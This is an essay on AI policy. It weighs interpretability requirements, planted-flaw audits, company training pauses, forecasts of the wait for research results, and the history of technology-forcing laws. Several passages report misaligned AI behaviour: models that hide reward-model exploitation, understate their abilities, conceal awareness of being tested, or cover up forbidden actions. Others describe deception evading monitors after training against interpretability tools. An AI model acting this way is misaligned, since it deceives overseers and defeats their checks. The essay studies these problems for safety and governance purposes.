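An understanding requirement has one advantage here. If legislators fixed the test in advance, a developer that passed could release its model without waiting for two governments to agree or for the public to change its mind. But the agency running the test would have to be willing to say that a developer had passed, and it might also pass a developer that should have failed. Westover expects companies to press hard to continue, and officials, with no principled way to judge the companies' safety arguments, to approve dangerous models. An agency judging explanations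 of a model's internals would face the same pressure, and could end the pause before anyone understood the model.

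## The case for a dated requirement that forces the research forward

A government could set the date itself, although critics and supporters of waiting both assume that science will decide how long the wait lasts. It might announce that from 2030 no developer may release a new frontier model unless its inspectors can reliably find serious hidden faults, and let releases continue until then. Developers would have a few years' notice and a strong reason to spend money on the problem. Lawyers call it technology forcing when the law sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that firms have to invent a way to meet it. The theory comes from environmental law, and its best-known example is the limit on car exhaust that Congress set in 1970.

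This approach gives up some safety at first, because developers would keep releasing unexplained models until the deadline. It would offer little to anyone who expects catastrophic models before 2030. It suits people who find today's models tolerable but worry about later ones.

### Setting the standard, the deadline and the penalty

The standard has to be one that no developer can meet today but that managers think they might meet by spending more on research. A complete account of a model's mechanisms is too far off, because a firm sure it would miss the deadline would do better to spend its money lobbying against the law. A disclosure rule wouldn't force any new research, since every developer can already comply. Reliable detection fits best, partly because legislators can raise the required detection rate in stages. They could require inspectors to find half of all test faults by 2028,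 say, and 90% by 2030. If nobody could find half by 2028, the government would know with two years left to change the plan.

The deadline has to apply to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which a federal testing centre must evaluate each model before release, but developers may ship if the centre runs late. The rule would then bind developers only when the centre had enough staff to keep up. Under technology forcing, a developer that misses the deadline cannot sell its model. But a slow examiner could then hold up a developer that deserved to pass, so the law would also need a time limit for the examiner and perhaps a right to a second examiner.

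Setting a date does not by itself force developers to create new technology. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months after the rules take effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such evaluators already exist, so developers would only have to sign a contract with one.

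How large must the penalty be? Suppose a research programme costs *c* and raises a firm's chance of passing by *d*, and the firm thinks the government will enforce the rule with probability *q*. The programme is worth paying for only if failing would cost the firm more than

$$L = \frac{c}{q \times d}$$

Take a programme that costs $500 million and lifts the chance of passing from 20% to 60%. If enforcement is certain, the firm should pay for it when failure would cost more than $1.25 billion. If the firm sees only a one in four chance of enforcement, failure has to cost more than $5 billion. (These figures are invented, but the relationship holds for any others.)

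Enforcement is most doubtful when every firm fails. A government can punish a single firm fairly easily, but punishing the whole industry would leave the country without new models, and officials would face great pressure to give way. Firms can foresee this, and might prefer to fail together rather than race to pass. Barring sales has an advantage over a fine because the first developer to pass would have the market for new models to itself until a rival caught up, which could be worth far more than avoiding a fine.

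Research can fail even when firms try hard, so the law also needs to allow exceptions. Officials could grant a one-year extension to a developer that disclosed its accounts and showed that it had spent an agreed amount on the research. They could charge a fee that rises with each extension, or allow release only to a limited group of customers. Without some exception, failed research would turn the rule into a de facto moratorium on the day of the deadline. If the fee is too low, firms will pay it and neglect the research. A rising fee is probably the best compromise, though a legislature would have to guess at the amounts.

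### Whether companies need forcing

Companies have several reasons to spend less on interpretability than the public would want. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* says the government should treat interpretability as the kind of risky research that industry is unlikely to take on because it may bring no immediate commercial return. A good inspection method makes other companies' models safer only if the firm that developed it publishes it, which also helps that firm's rivals. Most of the people a serious failure would hurt are not the firm's customers. Inspecting a model can even be bad for business, because a firm that finds signs of deceit has to fix them or explain why it didn't, when it could have sold the model without looking.

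Companies have some commercial reasons to do this work without a legal requirement. In 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability in industries that pay extra for explanations, and he told competitors to invest in it themselves if they didn't want Anthropic to have that advantage. Public pressure can also lead companies to reassign staff quickly. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more are following. No law required these transfers, but they cover many kinds of safety work, and it is unclear how many of these people will study what happens inside the models.

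The larger doubt is whether more money and staff would solve the field's problem. Technology forcing works well when engineers know roughly what to build but their employers would rather not pay for it. If interpretability needs an idea that nobody has had yet, a deadline may lead to a great deal of spending without any model meeting the requirement.

### A test with planted flaws

A legal standard needs a test that doesn't depend on experts agreeing about an explanation. One candidate is similar to testing airport security by sending dummy weapons through the scanners. An examiner makes 30 copies of a developer's model and trains a different hidden flaw into each. One copy might write insecure code for a particular company, and another might understate its own abilities. The examiner adds some clean copies and gives them all to the developer's inspectors, who get the parameters, a fixed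 time and no hints. For each copy, the inspectors must say whether it has a flaw and, if so, describe it. The clean copies are included so that inspectors can't score well by reporting a flaw in every copy.

Suppose the inspectors find all 30 flaws. They may still miss some flaws in general and have been lucky this time. If their true miss rate is *m*, they find all 30 with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>30</sup>. The largest miss rate that the result leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

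$$(1-m)^{30} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

Inspectors with a perfect score could therefore still be missing almost one flaw in ten. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to find 299 flaws without a miss, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. A single miss among the 30 raises the limit from about 10% to about 15%.

A 10% miss rate is tolerable for minor faults. But if a model has five serious flaws and the inspectors have a 10% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that they miss at least one.

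The pass mark is also hard to set. If the law required 30 out of 30, inspectors who missed only 5% of flaws would fail almost four times in five. Allowing retries would help them, but it would also help worse inspectors. A team that misses 10% of flaws has a 4% chance of a perfect score on one attempt and a 35% chance of at least one perfect score in ten. The examiner would have to plant new flaws each time and count every attempt, including the failures.

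Developers should not choose the examiner either, since a friendly one could plant flaws that are easy to find. Anthropic's June proposal would address a similar problem, which The Decoder calls "evaluator shopping", with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies.

Passing would show only that the inspectors are good. They would then have to inspect the model the developer wants to sell, and the developer would have to fix any serious faults they found before releasing it.

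### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues describe the nearest thing to a trial of this test, an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. One team wrote fake documents about 52 quirks supposedly found in reward models, the AI systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such quirk was giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. The team trained a language model on the documents, then trained it to exploit some of the quirks and to hide this. The model went on to exploit other quirks that it had only read about, so it had apparently picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of habits.

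Four other teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This is encouraging, but a legislator can learn little from it about miss rates, because all four teams were looking for the same flaw. Estimating a miss rate would require a team to look for many flaws, perhaps thirty. It also doesn't show what interpretability can do alone. Besides using sparse autoencoders, the successful teams questioned the model and searched its training data, where the fake documents described the quirks in plain English. Training data will seldom describe a flaw that arises by accident. Later that year Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when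 a second agent pooled the findings of many attempts. Agents have improved a great deal since, so those rates are probably out of date.

### Why a pass might mislead

The arithmetic holds only if planted flaws are representative of the flaws that matter, and they may not be. An examiner usually plants a flaw by briefly training the model further on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that such training leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal the subject, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A flaw that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such trace, so inspectors could become very good at finding planted flaws and remain poor at finding others. The examiner could mix the planted flaws into longer training runs, or add natural flaws that a developer had found by other means and not yet made public. But there may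 be few of those, and the examiner cannot include kinds of flaw that nobody has noticed.

The other objection is that developers could make the inspection tool unreliable by training models on its results. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the questions a developer keeps out of training to check what a model has really learned. He says that developers should be "very hesitant" to train a model directly on what the tools show. If inspectors find a feature for deceit and the developer trains the model until that feature stops activating, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them using parts of the network that the tool does not read. The scan would look clean either way, so the tool would no longer provide an independent check.

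Amodei adds that even consulting the scan repeatedly, to decide what to change in training, slowly spoils it in the same way. This is in slight tension with his analogy of a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Presumably he thinks a few rounds do little harm. A developer with billions of dollars at stake on a deadline would want to repeat the cycle many more times, so a dated requirement would add to the pressure he warns about.

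A regulator could keep some interpretability tools secret so that developers couldn't train their models against them. But the rule is meant to make developers build better tools, and they can't improve tools they never see. Giving outside evaluators access to the training process might work better, since they could check whether anyone was using the tools in training.

### Paying for the research instead

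Governments can encourage the research without threatening to stop releases. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that the federal government make interpretability a strategic priority and support it through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets a specification if someone invents it. Unlike technology forcing, this approach rewards success without penalizing firms that fail, and it cannot turn into a moratorium. The memo also recommends research agreements under which agencies and companies would look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses and then study the causes.

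The memo also proposes using federal purchasing. Agencies that buy AI for national security or similar work would prefer systems that people understand better, and would count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost when comparing bids. That might matter to a company that wants military contracts, but one that sells mainly to businesses and the public could ignore it. Officials would also have to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which the memo says is hard at present. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology start work on measures, but says this may be premature.

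A prize or a purchasing rule needs a reliable test almost as much as a ban does. But a bad test in a prize competition wastes some prize money, whereas under a ban it would keep harmless models off the market or give the public false confidence in dangerous ones. That is a good reason to run the planted-flaw test as a competition for a couple of years before any law depends on it.

Disclosure is an even lighter requirement, and in 2025 Amodei thought it was enough for the time being. The memo expresses less confidence that disclosure would show which companies are doing sufficient work. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough" and called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An examiner can attempt all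 of those tests without looking inside the model.

### Pacing as companies practise it

Pacing would limit the speed of development directly instead of setting a date for a scientific result. Because it doesn't depend on a single discovery, regulators can set short delays and adjust them as they learn more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules might come before any international agreement.

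Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, to check that the companies keep their safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would need government help because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. He does not insist on that order.

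His five principles for legislation, published on November 30, go further than checking models before sale. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. To slow AI self-improvement, companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

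The last principle comes closest to an understanding requirement. It would block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Somebody would have to decide how much improvement corresponds to a given gain in capability. Part of the answer could be a minimum score on a planted-flaw test, which a regulator could raise as models grew stronger. If the regulator raised it faster than the science advanced, this rule too could stop development for an unknown time.

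Companies have already carried out some short pauses. In the first, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems, tightened network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls, and restarted a large one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pause at that level, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports, and it had never before paused any development over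 safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

OpenAI paused again in September, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that the pause came after a research model had gained limited internet access, and that it ended on October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

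During that pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those nuclear and aviation engineers write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as engineers are in those fields.

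Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). He called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will keep it out of research on making later models more capable. The company has also paused general release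 of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse.

These pauses could be short because the companies were mostly waiting for things engineers know how to build, such as network controls and monitoring. No company waited until it could explain its model, and a pause for that purpose would have no similar list of tasks to finish. The companies also judged for themselves when they had done enough. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle.

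## How long the wait would last

People on both sides say explaining a frontier model could take decades, but few name a date or say exactly what researchers would have to achieve by then.

### Amodei's bet and Anthropic's goal

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that on the field's current trajectory he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between the spring of 2030 and the spring of 2035. He had in mind a scan with a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to lie or weak points that let users get around a model's safeguards. This is close to the reliable-detection standard and far short of a complete account. He was optimistic because of recent progress. A year earlier, researchers could neither trace a model's reasoning nor pick out millions of concepts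 inside it, and by 2025 they could do some of both.

Anthropic's own goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 was more ambitious, and as of early December 2026 the company has not reached it. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools for reading a model's internal activity, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the deadline is the end of 2027, Anthropic has another year. Amodei made his longer bet about twenty months ago, and it is not yet settled.

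### Two leading teams change course

The best evidence that a complete account is far off comes from people who spent years pursuing one. Robert Wiblin, introducing a September 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to learn enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. A rule requiring proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would need such a guarantee.

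In December 2025 his team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chose safety problems on which partial understanding could help. The team describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach, but it does not rule out success with more time and investment, and it does not ask others to stop trying.

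Their experience with sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool for finding features, was a major reason for this. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a short list of features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would count as understanding. Researchers also tried the tool on practical tasks, with mostly disappointing results. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it generally didn't.

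One way to measure how much an autoencoder leaves out is to replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had already estimated that this usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means replacing activations at several layers at once, which may weaken the model further. An explanation built from the autoencoder's features would therefore have described a much weaker model than the real one.

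Nanda and colleagues also had a more encouraging reason for the change, which was that partial understanding had started to be useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at detecting tests. Without explaining the rest of the network, Lindsey's team found the pattern of activity associated with detecting a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

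A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team's main project used to be fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into readable parts and describing how they interact. The team now focuses on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail. A complete account has proved difficult, and other work has become urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when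 it did so.

Both teams had strong reasons to hope that full reverse engineering would succeed, so their doubts about it count for more than an outsider's. But neither team gives a date, and their decisions don't establish how long the wait would be. A team that expects dangerous models within two years might sensibly drop a project that needs fifteen, even if it were sure the project would succeed.

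The shift in priorities may lengthen the wait for a complete account, since fewer people are now working on one. A commenter on the DeepMind post imagined Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years, and argued that such planning steers people away from the deepest discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The shift probably shortens the wait for reliable detection, because much of both teams' work is now finding faults in current models.

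### Translating activations into words

One of the newer tools shows that the wait for detection and the wait for a complete account are no longer the same length. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model as a pair. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the first copy must include useful information in its description.

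Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents using the method also did better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which the winning teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise could search.

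That is progress towards detection, but it explains little about mechanisms. A description may include a model's suspicion that it is being tested without explaining how the model computed that suspicion. The description may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, although they checked their audit findings by independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new direction, objects that the translating model can hallucinate the thoughts an inspector hopes to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

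Other reading tools are getting better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that picks out the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the version Anthropic had introduced shortly before.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis showed parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance. If an analyst checks 200 quantities that have nothing to do with emotion, about ten of them will pass the usual 5% test of significance.

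*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem with neural networks. Its main demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random parameters instead of trained ones, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for signs of whether each sentence was positive or negative. They found correlations, and a simple probe could predict the answer with some success. One likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about the words it received, and the probe itself can learn that "wonderful" tends to appear in positive reviews.

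A standard correction for chance would remove the weak correlations in this example, but other cases are harder. The paper reviews studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in untrained networks, and in which circuit-discovery methods produced explanations of networks that had no relevant mechanism. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and accepting only results stronger than those from the copy. Such copies are easy to make, but the paper calls this test a low bar.

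The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Large networks have a lot of redundancy, so several routes may each be enough to produce the answer, and if a researcher disables one component, others may take over its job. More data of the same kind will not show which route is the "real" explanation. Better-targeted interventions on the network may help. The paper also suggests judging an explanation by how well it answers a stated set of questions, instead of looking for the one true algorithm.

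Under a rule that requires a complete account of how a model works, decades of work might therefore not narrow the possible explanations to one. This is less of a problem for a rule that requires detecting flaws, because researchers can test whether a method finds planted flaws without choosing between explanations.

### The dispute over legible neurons

The most optimistic recent work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, the mixing of many concepts in the same neurons. If Cammarata is right, researchers can mostly read the neurons directly, without first untangling the network as widespread superposition would require.

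Cammarata helped find the original evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah traced a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car concept there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and that he never saw a second example. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in old image models to design faults. In one such model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements that left its size and training data unchanged.

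Many neurons in language models still seem to have several functions. Cammarata thinks most of these neurons started with a single function and gained others related to it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

The essay's figures come from early audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to be included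 and on what counts as "one thing".

In November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published fuller tests on a related model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked the descriptions in several ways:

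- A second model, given a description, could tell a passage that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73% of the damage they could have repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
- From the descriptions, a model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, or word fragments.

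These are good results, though the first test is fairly easy because random text will rarely resemble the text that activates a neuron. A small rise in loss can also hide a larger drop in ability, as Bushnaq pointed out about sparse autoencoders.

Critics soon asked whether the findings would hold for other models and texts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to favour Goodfire. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it had far more in total. If frontier models continue the pattern, each generation will have more neurons for researchers to explain.

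testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts that some of the work should carry over to other models but asks which texts Goodfire used. People want interpretability partly to foresee what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. The post therefore proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn on the spot, and on prompts designed to break its safeguards. For an understanding requirement, these matter more than ordinary text, since a flaw that shows up in ordinary text is easier to find by ordinary testing.

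Other researchers agree with parts of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for related ideas, so people can still read them. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that later training had hidden in a model, but were usually worse at spotting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

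Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting little superposition in the neurons but some in the residual stream, the shared channel that a model's layers use to pass information to one another. If so, researchers could label the neurons and still struggle to follow what passes between them.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in reporting progress. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership. But the Anthropic fellows' results make it harder to dismiss the claim as salesmanship, and they shorten the likely wait for a decent parts list. A parts list would still fall short of explaining how the parts produce a lie or a line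 of computer code. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field still needs a clearer idea of what a circuit is.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Much interpretability work is repetitive, and agents can do it. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. A person labelling one a minute around the clock would need about 1,900 years, while ten thousand agents working at the same speed would finish in 69 days. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions and run experiments to test them, and they could also run the comparisons with random networks.

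If the agents did not have to be as capable as the model they study, regulators could use an older model that they trust more. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If that holds for frontier models, interpretability might keep pace with capabilities.

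Agents are less certain to help with conceptual problems, such as choosing between explanations that fit equally well. They may solve these too, but nobody can estimate how long that would take by assuming that more agents would finish proportionally faster. If the law's wording barred internal use of new models, researchers would have to automate the work with the agents they already had.

### Turning a yearly chance into a wait

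Suppose that each year researchers have the same chance, *p*, of meeting the standard for the first time. The chance that the public is still waiting after *n* years is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

and the average wait is 1/*p* years. With a 5% chance each year, the average wait is 20 years. The median is shorter, at about 14 years, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

| Chance of success each year | Average wait | First year by which success is more likely than not | Chance of still waiting after 20 years |
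|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 4th | 1% |
| 10% | 10 years | 7th | 12% |
| 5% | 20 years | 14th | 36% |
| 2% | 50 years | 35th | 67% |

Which row of the table applies depends largely on the standard. Disclosure fits no row, since developers could comply at once. For reliable detection, Amodei's bet is a starting point. He gave no probability, but if "strongly" means 80% within ten years, the yearly chance is about 15% and the average wait a little under seven years. Someone who distrusts a company chief's optimism might halve the yearly chance, which would double the average wait. For a complete account, even 5% a year looks optimistic now that two of the leading teams have turned to other work. Proof that a model has no dangerous mechanism probably belongs near the bottom of the table too, given Nanda's doubts about guarantees.

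The yearly chance of success could change. If it started at 5% and agents raised it by five percentage points every year, success would become more likely than not in the fifth year instead of the fourteenth. People may also be unsure which row applies. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20%, because automation works well, or 2%, because it doesn't. Success is then more likely than not within nine years, but the average wait is 27.5 years and there is a 27% chance of waiting more than thirty. Based on these same odds, a forecaster could expect success within a decade while a critic warns that it could take decades.

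The standard might also be impossible to meet. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes, and replies to, the view that faithful explanations must grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. The redundancy in large networks is also a reason to doubt that a single complete account exists. If there is a 10% chance that nobody can ever meet the standard, there is the same chance that the ban is permanent, unless legislators change the law. The average wait is then infinite, but the median rises only from 14 years to 16, assuming a 5% chance each year of meeting the standard if it can be met.

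Each year without success would also make it more likely that the standard was impossible to meet. On the same assumptions, the probability that it was impossible would rise from 10% at the start to 24% after 20 years without success, and to 46% after 40.

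## What happened when past laws required technology that did not exist

The length of the wait also depends on the law that imposes it. American lawmakers have several times made the sale of a product depend on technology that nobody could yet supply, with very different results. Car makers did develop the exhaust controls that a 1970 law demanded, though they met one of its limits eighteen years late. California ordered car makers in 1990 to sell electric cars, dropped the original deadlines, and had a large market for them two decades later. A California law from 1976 still blocks new nuclear plants. Another, from 2007, kept new pistol designs out of the state's shops for ten years, and no gun maker ever complied with it.

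### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 31, 1970 gave car makers until the 1975 model year to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by at least 90% from the levels allowed in 1970. Regulators set the limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and a car had to meet them for 50,000 miles. The 1974 limits were still 28 and 3 grams per mile. The amendments also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides in 1976.

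Engineers already had a device in mind, the catalytic converter. Eugene Houdry had patented one for cars in the 1950s. It is a canister in the exhaust system with a metal coating that helps turn harmful gases into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol ruined the coating, so the government also ordered oil companies to supply unleaded fuel by July 1974.

Congress allowed the companies one exception, a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant it if the companies had tried in good faith, the technology was unavailable, the public interest required a delay, and the findings of the National Academy of Sciences were consistent with a suspension. Volvo applied in March 1972, and four American companies soon followed. In May the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, rejected all the applications.

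He had little direct evidence that they could comply. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the data came from 500 test cars, of which only one had met the limits and none had gone the full 50,000 miles. His staff therefore predicted how clean the cars would be at that distance from their emissions at 4,000 miles:

$$E_{50{,}000} = E_{4{,}000} \times D$$

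Here *D* is a deterioration factor that accounts for the ageing of the converter. The academy used 2.5. The EPA used 0.8 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. A car that emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would be expected to emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and pass easily, but 0.75 grams under the academy's and fail badly. General Motors had not tested the best type of converter, so the EPA calculated what one of its cars without a converter would emit if fitted with one that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

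The companies appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. It told the agency to show that its predictions were reliable, but did not order a suspension. The judges put that burden on the EPA because they thought wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one. The academy expected a year's delay to add little pollution, since 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. A mistaken refusal could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended.

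The D.C. Circuit also wrote that if the big three carmakers all missed the limits, the EPA's theoretical power to shut them down "would undoubtedly never be exercised". The judges expected the government to relax the limits at the last minute instead, to whatever the slowest company could meet. Ford was ahead at the time, and cleaner cars cost more and drove worse, so a late change would have punished the company that had done the most to comply.

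Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension in April but set interim limits at about half the 1974 levels. He set stricter limits for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so that every company would have to fit converters there first. He feared that fitting them to every car at once would cause parts shortages and faulty assembly. The US Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his ruling.

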